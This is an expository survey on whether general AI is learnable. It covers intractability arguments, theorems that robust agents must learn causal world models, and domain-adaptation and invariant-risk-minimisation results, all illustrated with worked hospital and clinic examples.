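### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

A different argument concerns how much computation learning needs. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their proof and rejects it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*.

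Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learning method can sample pairs of a situation and what a human did in it. It has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that chooses suitable behaviour more often than chance. This is a weak requirement. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, chance gives 1%, and the program only has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations grow more complex. The method also only has to find such a program some of the time.

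Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The problem consists of labelled examples and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve this problem, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. Since no fast method exists for Perfect-vs-Chance, the argument goes, none exists for AI-by-Learning.

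Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses the same letter, D, for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured (a human chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess), and a method that can learn such behaviour may fail on the arbitrary data in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every function, which researchers have known for decades.

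To illustrate the error, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is also intractable. But neural networks learned it in 2012, which they could do because their inductive bias suits natural images.

Defenders of the proof might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes arbitrary functions. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small. People usually do long calculations on paper, and if the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible, but we can conclude little about intelligence from the example.

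Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as he presents it, but it does not show that learning human-like intelligence is feasible, as he acknowledges. Any new proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the limits of the human brain

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He considers human intelligence highly specialised. He argued that people play chess badly compared with computers because they cannot remember enough positions to search through the possible moves.

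Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and AI foundation models as approximations of such a system. He thought it more impressive that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

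In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if a brain could compute anything with unlimited resources, a real brain has finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

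Their argument against AI that can do everything is also about resources. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Planning in arbitrary environments can require enormous computation in the worst case, much of which a specialist avoids by handling only a restricted set of environments. They point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction by concentrating on that one problem. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity.

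The energy argument is less convincing if tasks share structure, because learning one then helps with others. Goldblum and colleagues found shared structure across quite different datasets, and they observe that general-purpose networks have replaced many specialised methods. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that some of these networks do best when they send each input to a specialised part. Such a network is still a single system handling many tasks, so the example supports specialisation within a system more than it supports separate systems.

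As an alternative to AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, but they leave open what counts as useful. This goal is at least as ambitious as many definitions of AGI, so part of the dispute is about whether "general" is the right word. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both LeCun and Hassabis thought large language models alone were not enough to reach human-level intelligence.

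Neither side claims that a finite system could do well in every computable environment. Hassabis uses generality to mean the ability to learn given enough time and data, which does not guarantee good zero-shot performance. A robot that could eventually learn to work in any kitchen might still make many mistakes in its first one.

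## What must an agent know to do well across many environments?

A delivery robot that does well in an unfamiliar hospital must already know something about how hospitals work. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a general result about what a controller needs, the good regulator theorem, under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. A regulator that does the same thing in every state fits that description without modelling anything, so the theorem does not prove that a good controller must contain a model of the system, although people often read it that way.

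Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low under a large enough set of distribution shifts.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without forming loops. It also lists how probable each value of a variable is, given the variable's direct causes. Suppose visitors are present in the robot's hospital half the time, and that they crowd the lift and fill the café:

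- the lift is crowded 50% of the time with visitors and 4% without;
- the café is full 90% of the time with visitors and 10% without.

The probability of any combination is then

P(visitors, café, lift) = P(visitors) × P(café | visitors) × P(lift | visitors).

Overall, the lift is crowded 27% of the time. An empty café is a sign that there are no visitors, so when the robot sees one, the probability of a crowded lift falls to 8.6%.

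An intervention is a change that something outside the system makes to a variable. If the hospital closes the café for repairs, the café is empty whether or not there are visitors. The factor P(café | visitors) drops out of the formula and the other two stay the same. An empty café is now no evidence about the lift, which is still crowded 27% of the time. Researchers write the new probabilities as P(lift | do(café = empty)), where "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation.

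The difference affects which route is best. As in the earlier example, taking the lift earns 8 points when it is free and −20 when it is crowded, and taking the corridor earns 4. If p is the probability of a crowded lift, the lift beats the corridor by 4 − 28p points on average, so it is better when p is below 1/7. Before the repairs, the lift is better by 1.6 points on average when the café is empty. After the café closes, the lift is worse by 3.6. A robot that has learned to take the lift whenever the café is empty now has an average regret of 3.6 points per trip, because the café was a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not in other environments. A robot that had the causal network and knew about the repairs would ignore the café and take the corridor.

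Richens and Everitt represent distribution shifts as interventions of this kind. Their main theorems use local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Such a rule might fix the value, add a constant, or swap yes and no. Hiding one of the agent's inputs also counts as a local intervention. Defining more complicated interventions requires already knowing which way the arrows point. A mixture applies several local interventions with set probabilities, such as closing the café on 30% of days.

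### What low regret implies

In the basic setting, an agent observes some of the variables, learns which shift has occurred, and makes a decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on the environment. Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

1. If the agent acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the whole causal network, both arrows and probabilities, for all the variables that influence its utility.
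2. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its choices determine an approximate network. When δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it. The approximate network may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.
3. Anyone who has an approximate network, with probabilities wrong by at most a small ε, can compute policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε.

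An approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under these shifts. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. To keep its utility high however the environment changes, the agent must account for the direct causes of its utility, the causes of those causes, and so on. In the hospital, the robot has to know that a crowded lift lengthens its trip and that visitors crowd the lift.

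The first two theorems assume that no single decision is best in every situation, since otherwise the agent could ignore its environment. They also hold only for "almost all" environments, with exceptions that depend on exact coincidences. For example, if visitors made the wait for the lift more erratic but left its average unchanged, the number of visitors would not affect the best route, and the robot's choices would reveal nothing about the visitors.

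The third theorem shows how compact the necessary knowledge can be. A network of 20 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes, needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities. Each variable has four possible local interventions, counting leaving it alone as one, which makes about a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures of interventions. An agent could not practise in a trillion environments, but it could work out a good policy for each from the network's arrows and 160 probabilities. The same network also works for any other objective that depends on these variables. The agent is therefore much better off than in the no-free-lunch theorems, where nothing learned in one case helps with another.

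### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof describes how an outside observer could reconstruct the network. The observer knows the robot's rewards and can change the hospital, but sees only which route the robot takes. The robot can never observe the café.

Suppose the observer first keeps all visitors out. The robot takes the lift, which reveals only that p, the probability of a crowded lift without visitors, is below 1/7. If the observer instead makes the lift crowded every day, the robot takes the corridor. The observer then mixes the two interventions, keeping visitors out on a fraction q of days and crowding the lift on the rest. The robot knows q but not which kind of day it is. The lift's average advantage is now

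q(4 − 28p) − 24(1 − q),

which is zero when q = 24 / (28(1 − p)). The observer tries different values of q and finds that the robot switches routes at about 0.893. Solving the equation gives p = 0.04, the true figure, even though the observer never looked at the lift.

Next, the observer repeats the test with visitors always present. The robot takes the corridor this time, so the observer mixes in days when the lift is always free. The robot switches to the lift at q = 0.286, which gives p = 0.5. Since adding visitors raises the probability of a crowded lift from 4% to 50%, visitors must be a cause of crowding. The full proof works backwards in this way from the utility to its direct causes and then to their causes.

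An observer can estimate p less precisely from an imperfect robot. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.5 points, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.874 and q = 0.911, so the observer learns only that p is between about 2% and 6%. With a regret of up to 1 point, the range is about 0% to 8%, so doubling the maximum regret doubles the possible error.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a choice between two decisions. They allowed the simulated agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift. The method found the correct direction of the arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers calculated the optimal policy instead of training the agents, and had the agent choose at random whenever the worse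 decision was within the permitted regret. The experiment therefore tests how well the method tolerates regret, but gives little evidence about what a trained network would contain.

### Which shifts and decisions the theorems cover

The premise requires the agent to have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including mixtures that no real hospital would produce. An agent that can handle only some of these mixtures may not have learned part of the causal network. For example, a robot that works only in one building where visiting hours never change could do without knowing how visitors affect the lift. Richens and Everitt expect that such an agent would still need some causal knowledge.

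Interventions do not cover every shift. They change how existing variables behave, so they cannot introduce a new one, such as a disease that did not exist when developers trained the system. They also leave out selection bias, where the way people collect cases distorts the sample. This limit weakens the third theorem more than the first two. An agent that does well in everything the world may present must handle the interventions the world contains as well as new variables, so it still needs the causal knowledge. But a good causal model of the old variables may not be enough to handle the new disease.

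The original proofs also exclude decisions that affect the agent's utility by changing the environment. They cover a pneumonia classifier, but not a robot that moves objects around a kitchen. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and shows how to apply its proof to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state.

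Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows exactly which shift has occurred, which few real systems would. This assumption makes their result stronger, because an agent that does well without this information could also do well with it, by ignoring it. Any knowledge the agent needs when it is told the shift, it must also need when it isn't told. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the change but cannot experiment on the patients, so they must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that performed as well as the doctor would need similar knowledge.

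### Many goals in one environment

A related question is what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in a single environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world internally. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) examined whether general agents need a world model, meaning information that can be used to predict the effects of actions.

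They consider goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order, or of a choice between several such sequences. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its policy determines the probability P of each transition, from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

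√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a probability of 0.9 and the agent handles goals up to depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible policy (δ = 0.5), the limit rises to 0.06. So even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have a fairly accurate model if it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible policy on all of them.

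The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose a lift button works on 90% of presses, and the robot has to bet on the next 100. Moving left first is a bet that at most k presses will work, and moving right first is a bet that more than k will. Moving right is the better bet when k is 89, and moving left is better when k is 90. An observer who sees where the robot switches can infer that the button works about 90% of the time.

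Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.01, the same formula (with depth 101 and δ = 0.1) allows an error of about 0.015, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. The theorem also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

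The environment in this theorem is finite, its rules never change, and the agent can observe its full state. The agent can also get from any state to any other, so it cannot make an irreversible mistake. Generality here means a wide range of goals in that one environment, so a robot could meet the theorem's conditions in hospital A and still fail in hospital B.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. Agents that choose partly at random must still learn about their environment, although an observer recovers a less accurate model from them. The extension to these agents requires δ to be below 1/2. In the button example, a robot that tosses a coin for its first move wins half of its bets whatever k is. This is at least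 half the best possible rate, so the robot's δ is at most 1/2, but its choices reveal nothing about the button. The paper also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough, where each goal is a choice between two sequences.

### When the agent must work out which environment it is in

In practice, the robot may not be told whether it is in a hospital with a busy lift. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to infer which environment it is in from its own experience. Their first theorem concerns pairs of environments in which a good policy passes through the same state, which they call a bottleneck, but has to take different actions there. Because the current state looks the same in both, the agent has to rely on its memory to choose the right action.

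The required difference depends on four quantities. The value gap is how much worse any wrong action at the bottleneck is than any right one. The discount factor γ reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion at each step of delay. ρ is a minimum probability that a near-optimal policy reaches the bottleneck, and the suboptimality is the most the agent may lose in either environment, compared with the best policy for it. If the agent reaches the bottleneck at step t in both environments, the theorem requires

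difference between memories ≥ 1 − 2 × suboptimality / (ρ × γ^t × value gap).

Total variation distance measures the difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose the value gap is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent always reaches the bottleneck at step 5. A wrong action there reduces the agent's value, measured from the start, by at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the agent's total loss may not exceed 0.1, it can take a wrong action at most 0.1 / 0.59, or about 17%, of the time. In environment A, it therefore takes actions that are right for A at least 83% of the time. In environment B, where those same actions are wrong, it takes them at most 17% of the time. Only the agent's memory can account for this change, so the two memory distributions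 must differ by at least 0.66.

The same reasoning shows when no agent can succeed in both environments. If nothing before the bottleneck distinguishes them, the agent's memories are identical and the difference is 0. Any agent then has a loss of at least 0.295, half of 0.59, in at least one environment. The theorem requires much less of an agent when the bottleneck comes late. At step 20, discounting reduces the loss from a wrong action so much that a suboptimality of 0.1 no longer requires any difference in memory.

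Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid world called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with one goal above and one below. In half of the environments the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and most of the agents have to discover this for themselves. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Memory of the last three steps, including actions | 88% |
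| Recurrent network, which can carry information through the whole episode | 75% |
| The same, with its past actions as an extra input | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

An agent that picked a branch at random would succeed half the time. The agents without memory did worse, because they often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. With so few training runs, the differences among the agents with memory may be due to chance.

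The researchers then tried to identify the environment from each agent's internal activity with a simple linear classifier. On the first visit to the fork, this was impossible for every agent they tested, since nothing in the corridor reveals the controls. After an agent with memory had tried one branch and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time. For agents without memory, its accuracy stayed at 50%. These results match the theorem, but Yamin and colleagues designed ForkWorld to fit the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

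Telling two environments apart takes less knowledge than a full model of either. If the same actions work well in two hospitals, the robot does not need to distinguish them. In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues show that the approximate effects of the agent's actions can also be worked out from its memory. This holds only if the memory contains enough to predict how well the agent could do on a further set of goals, chosen to test one-step predictions.

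### Is this information a "world model"?

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who knew the policy for every shift could calculate the model. A giant table listing the right decision for every shift would meet this condition, even though it does no causal reasoning. The theorems therefore do not establish that the agent contains something like a map or a simulator that it consults before acting, though the phrase "world model" may suggest this.

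The term "world model" also has no agreed definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several kinds of predictive model. Zhu adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every policy counts, it is not very informative to say that general agents contain world models, though this is not an objection to the theorems, which Zhu does not discuss there.

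The papers that prove the theorems also differ in how they use the term "world model". Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment in which a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and they present it as early evidence that such networks can learn world models. The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues defines a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities. It distinguishes this from the use of the term for a representation of the current state, and gives the Othello experiment as an example of that use.

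The narrow definition makes the claim precise by specifying which probabilities an observer can recover and how large the errors can be. It leaves open whether the agent uses this information to plan. Richens and Everitt hope that people could extract causal models from capable agents to understand the systems those agents control, which would be useful even if the agents don't use the models to plan.

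### Why the knowledge may be hard to acquire

These theorems support part of the claim that general AI is hard to build. An agent with low regret across many shifts needs accurate knowledge of every cause that matters to its objective, and lower regret requires more accurate knowledge. No design can avoid this, because the proofs make no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

However, the theorems describe agents that already perform well and do not show that any training method will produce one. Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but they warn that the incentive may not be enough. For instance, if two causal models fit the training data equally well, more training on the same data cannot reveal which is correct.

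Training can also fail when an agent has all the information it needs. In ForkWorld, a recurrent network that was given information on whether the controls were swapped still failed in about a fifth of its tests, while an agent with no memory solved the task every time with the same information.

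## Why does training data leave behaviour in new environments undecided?

Two causal models that fit the training data equally well can disagree about a new environment. This can happen with only two yes-or-no variables.

### One set of data, two explanations

Suppose a clinic tests patients for a gut bacterium (X = 1 if the patient carries it) and for bowel inflammation (Y = 1 if the patient has it). In the clinic's records, half the patients carry the bacterium, half have inflammation, and the two results agree for 90% of patients. A program trained on these records predicts a 90% chance of inflammation for carriers and a 10% chance for everyone else. A clinic in a second town, which can test only for the bacterium, starts using the program. There, 18% of patients are carriers.

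A carrier's chance of inflammation in the new town depends on why carriers are rarer. Perhaps inflammation helps the bacterium to grow, so Y causes X, and inflammation is less common in this town. If 90% of inflamed patients and 10% of the others still carry the bacterium, a carrier rate of 18% means that 10% of patients have inflammation. Alternatively, the bacterium causes the inflammation, so X causes Y, and the bacterium has spread less widely. Carriers then have the same 90% risk as before. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers would be:

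| | Inflammation causes the bacterium | The bacterium causes inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with inflammation | 90 | 162 |
| Carriers without inflammation | 90 | 18 |
| Non-carriers with inflammation | 10 | 82 |
| Non-carriers without inflammation | 810 | 738 |
| A carrier's chance of inflammation | 50% | 90% |

The old records and the new test results are identical in both cases, and more of either would only confirm the same percentages. The left-hand column shows a label shift and the right-hand column a covariate shift. Each has a standard treatment, but the program cannot determine which shift has occurred.

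The difference can affect decisions. If a drug benefits a patient with inflammation by 1 point and harms a patient without it by 2 points, treating a carrier gains 0.7 points on average when the chance of inflammation is 90% and loses 0.5 when it is 50%. Treating every carrier therefore has a regret of 0.5 per carrier in the 50% case, and treating none has a regret of 0.7 in the 90% case. Treating a random 58% of carriers limits the regret to about 0.29 in both cases, and no policy based on the test alone can guarantee less. This limit applies to any system with the same information, however intelligent it is.

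Several kinds of extra information would settle the question. A biologist might know whether the bacterium causes the inflammation or the inflammation causes the bacterium to be present. The clinic could clear the bacterium with an antibiotic and see whether the inflammation goes away. The new town's overall rate of inflammation would be enough, since it is 10% in one case and 24.4% in the other. Properly diagnosing a few dozen carriers would also be enough.

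Richens and Everitt use a similar example to argue that transferring a predictor to a new environment involves a hidden causal discovery problem. Without further assumptions, the joint distribution of X and Y does not determine which causes the other. Unlabelled data from the new environment can in principle reveal this if someone knows what changed. If the clinic knew the new town had introduced a drug that acts only on inflammation, the drop in carriers would show that inflammation affects the bacterium. In the example, the clinic sees the drop but doesn't know what caused it.

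*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) formalises the question. The correct labels in a new environment are identifiable if the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs, together with stated assumptions, determine P(Y | X) for every input that occurs there. In the clinic's case, the answer depends on whether we assume covariate shift or label shift.

### A bound on the error in a new environment

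Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known bound for this problem in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. As Zhao presents it, the bound applies to any rule h from a fixed class of yes-or-no classifiers:

error in the new environment ≤ error in the old environment + d/2 + λ*.

Ordinary training reduces the old error. The divergence d measures how different the old and new inputs are, judged by how often rules in the class disagree on them. Each pair of rules disagrees on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ*, is the sum of the error rates in the two environments for the best joint predictor h*, the single rule in the class for which that sum is lowest.

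On new inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

For the bacterium test there are four possible rules: always predict inflammation, never predict it, agree with the test, or contradict it. The rule that agrees with the test has an old error of 0.1. It disagrees with "never" on carriers, who are 50% of the old patients and 18% of the new ones, so d/2 is 0.32. It is also the best joint predictor, with an error of 0.1 in each place, so λ* is 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.62, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss, while the true error is 0.1 under either explanation. The overall error rate is the same in both columns of the table, although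 the right treatment for carriers differs between them.

Developers can estimate the error in the old environment and the divergence from data they have, but λ* depends on labels from the new environment. This limits domain-adversarial training, a popular method that trains one network to produce features that a second network cannot use to tell the two environments apart. The method reduces the divergence, but Zhao warns that it can increase λ*. In the worst case, the features of healthy patients in the new hospital could match those of sick patients in the old one, and vice versa. The features from the two hospitals would then look identical overall, but every prediction in the new hospital could be wrong.

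### Impossibility results

Another 2010 paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál, examines whether a learner without labels from the new environment could succeed under weaker assumptions. It shows that covariate shift does not guarantee success when only one of the divergence and λ* is small.

An artificial case shows why a small divergence is not enough. Suppose the only input is a patient's record number. The old patients have odd numbers, the new ones have even numbers, and the permitted rules are of the form "everyone above number k is sick". Such rules barely separate the two groups, so the divergence is small. Covariate shift also holds, because no number occurs in both groups and so none changes its label. Yet all the old patients could be sick and all the new ones healthy.

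The other case is a new environment with inputs that never occurred in training. Like the no-free-lunch proof, Zhao's proof pairs two labelling rules that agree on every old input and give opposite answers on the new ones, but in Zhao's proof the old environment can be perfectly regular.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) extends this to the features a network extracts from its inputs. If a set of features helps in one new environment, there are infinitely many others in which it does worse than a constant prediction. We can build one by choosing an input that never occurred in training and on which the features lead to a different answer from the constant, then making that input very common and giving it the label the constant predicts.

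Unlabelled data from the new environment can be essential even if each input keeps the same label. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem about learners that must choose from a fixed class of rules without using inputs from the new environment. In some problems, the right rule depends on which of two kinds of input will occur there, and no amount of labelled data from the old environment can make up for not knowing which.

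These are worst-case results, and the differences between real hospitals are not chosen to make a classifier fail. The results mean that a guarantee requires an assumption about how environments are related, as well as data.

### Spurious features and invariance

One such assumption is that some relationships stay the same everywhere while others vary. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In most of the training photographs, cows are on green pasture and camels are in the desert, so the network learns to classify the landscape, which is a spurious feature, and fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

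Features that merely coincide with the right label are often easier to learn than the features that define it. A large patch of green is a simpler pattern than the shape of a cow, so the preference for simplicity that helps networks learn from regular data can also lead them to identify cows by the grass behind them. If every training environment had the same share of cows on grass, nothing in the data would show that the background was unreliable. But if cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the difference suggests that it is. Developers usually lose this information by shuffling all their data together.

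Arjovsky and colleagues use a small numerical example to show how to exploit the clue. A cause X₁ varies randomly with variance σ². The quantity to predict is Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ². An effect, X₂, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear predictor in each is:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
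|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ only | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the rule based on the cause, X₁, is the same in both environments, but it is much less accurate in training. When σ² is 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both inputs, so ordinary training produces a rule that relies on X₂. But if a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, the rule that uses both inputs is wrong by about 900,000, while the error of the X₁ rule does not change.

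Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the stable rule in these steps:

1. Keep the data from each training environment separate.
2. Choose a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from those features.
3. Accept the pair only if w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.
4. Among the accepted pairs, choose the one with the lowest total error.

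The condition in step 3 is hard to enforce because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ make the whole prediction and fixes w as multiplication by 1. It then minimises

Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

R_e is the average error in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A slope of zero means that scaling all the predictions up or down a little would not reduce the error. The prediction 0.96 X₂, for instance, incurs a penalty in both environments because it is slightly too large when σ² is 10 and slightly too small when σ² is 20. The prediction 1.00 X₁ needs no adjustment in either.

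To test the method on images, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not, but the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong, so it could reach at most 75% accuracy from shape alone. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
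|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM removed most of the failure without information about which feature was spurious. However, the researchers had designed the problem to suit the method, with one unreliable feature whose reliability visibly varied.

The method also assumes that the way Y arises from its causes stays the same apart from the amount of noise. In the clinic's case, if inflammation causes the bacterium and the rate of inflammation varies between the training towns, the link between the test and inflammation varies too, so no useful rule based on the test would pass step 3.

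### How many training environments does invariance need?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) works for linear problems if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number required by their proof grows with the number of input dimensions, and images can have hundreds of thousands. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they left the non-linear case open.

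Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training environments invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs in a simpler model of the problem. The label determines some invariant features, whose link to it is the same in every environment, and d_e environmental features, whose link to it changes between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each training environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, its best solution relies on environmental features.

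An example with two environmental features shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose a scanner artefact and a metal marker both correlate with disease, with strengths of 2 and 1 in hospital A, and 1 and 2 in hospital B. The strength of each feature's link differs between the hospitals, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both, so IRM accepts the sum as invariant. In a new hospital where both links are reversed, a higher sum would indicate a lower chance of disease. A third training hospital with strengths of 2 and 2 would have ruled out the sum, because its strength there is 4. Each extra training environment can rule out some of these combinations, but more become possible as the number of environmental features grows.

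The false solution also performs better in training than the true one, because it uses all the invariant features plus some extra information. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor that uses only environmental features can beat the best invariant predictor in training. They expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than a developer has training environments.

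In the non-linear case, even many training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features for inputs near the training environments. For all other inputs, it uses every feature, as a plainly trained predictor would. Very few training inputs fall into this second group, so they barely affect the penalty. With 1,000 environmental features, their share can be less than one in a trillion. But in a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls into the second group. If the link between the environmental features and the label has also reversed, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

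This result proves that a bad solution exists with an almost perfect training score, so a good IRM score does not guarantee that a predictor will generalise. The proof leaves open whether training would find that solution, which depends on the network's inductive bias. Training environments that covered the whole range of possibilities would solve the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then work about as well as IRM.

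Other critics found more practical problems with IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 can miss the right predictor when each environment has too little data, even if there are enough environments. The example with X₁ and X₂ suggests why, because the best weights on X₂ in the two environments, 0.95 and 0.98, are so close that a small sample might not reveal the difference.

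Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their results also apply to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the error in the worst training environment. This can stop a large group from hiding failures in a small one, but Zhao notes that it cannot protect a group that is missing from the training data. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) proposes a further variant of IRM and discusses how to train when the data lacks environment labels.

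### Comparisons with plain training

Two of IRM's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, soon questioned whether special methods helped in practice. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image collections, each divided into several environments. They trained every method on some of the environments, tested it on another, and tuned them all with equal care. Carefully tuned plain training did about as well as the methods designed for generalisation.

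When developers choose among trained models, picking the one that scores best in the new environment uses information they would not have in real use. If they instead go by scores in the training environments, they may choose the model that relies most on spurious features.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" suggested why plain training might do well on ordinary image collections. People usually label pictures by looking at them, so the picture causes the label, and the link between the two hardly varies from place to place. A tumour scan labelled from a biopsy is different, because the disease causes both the image and the biopsy result.

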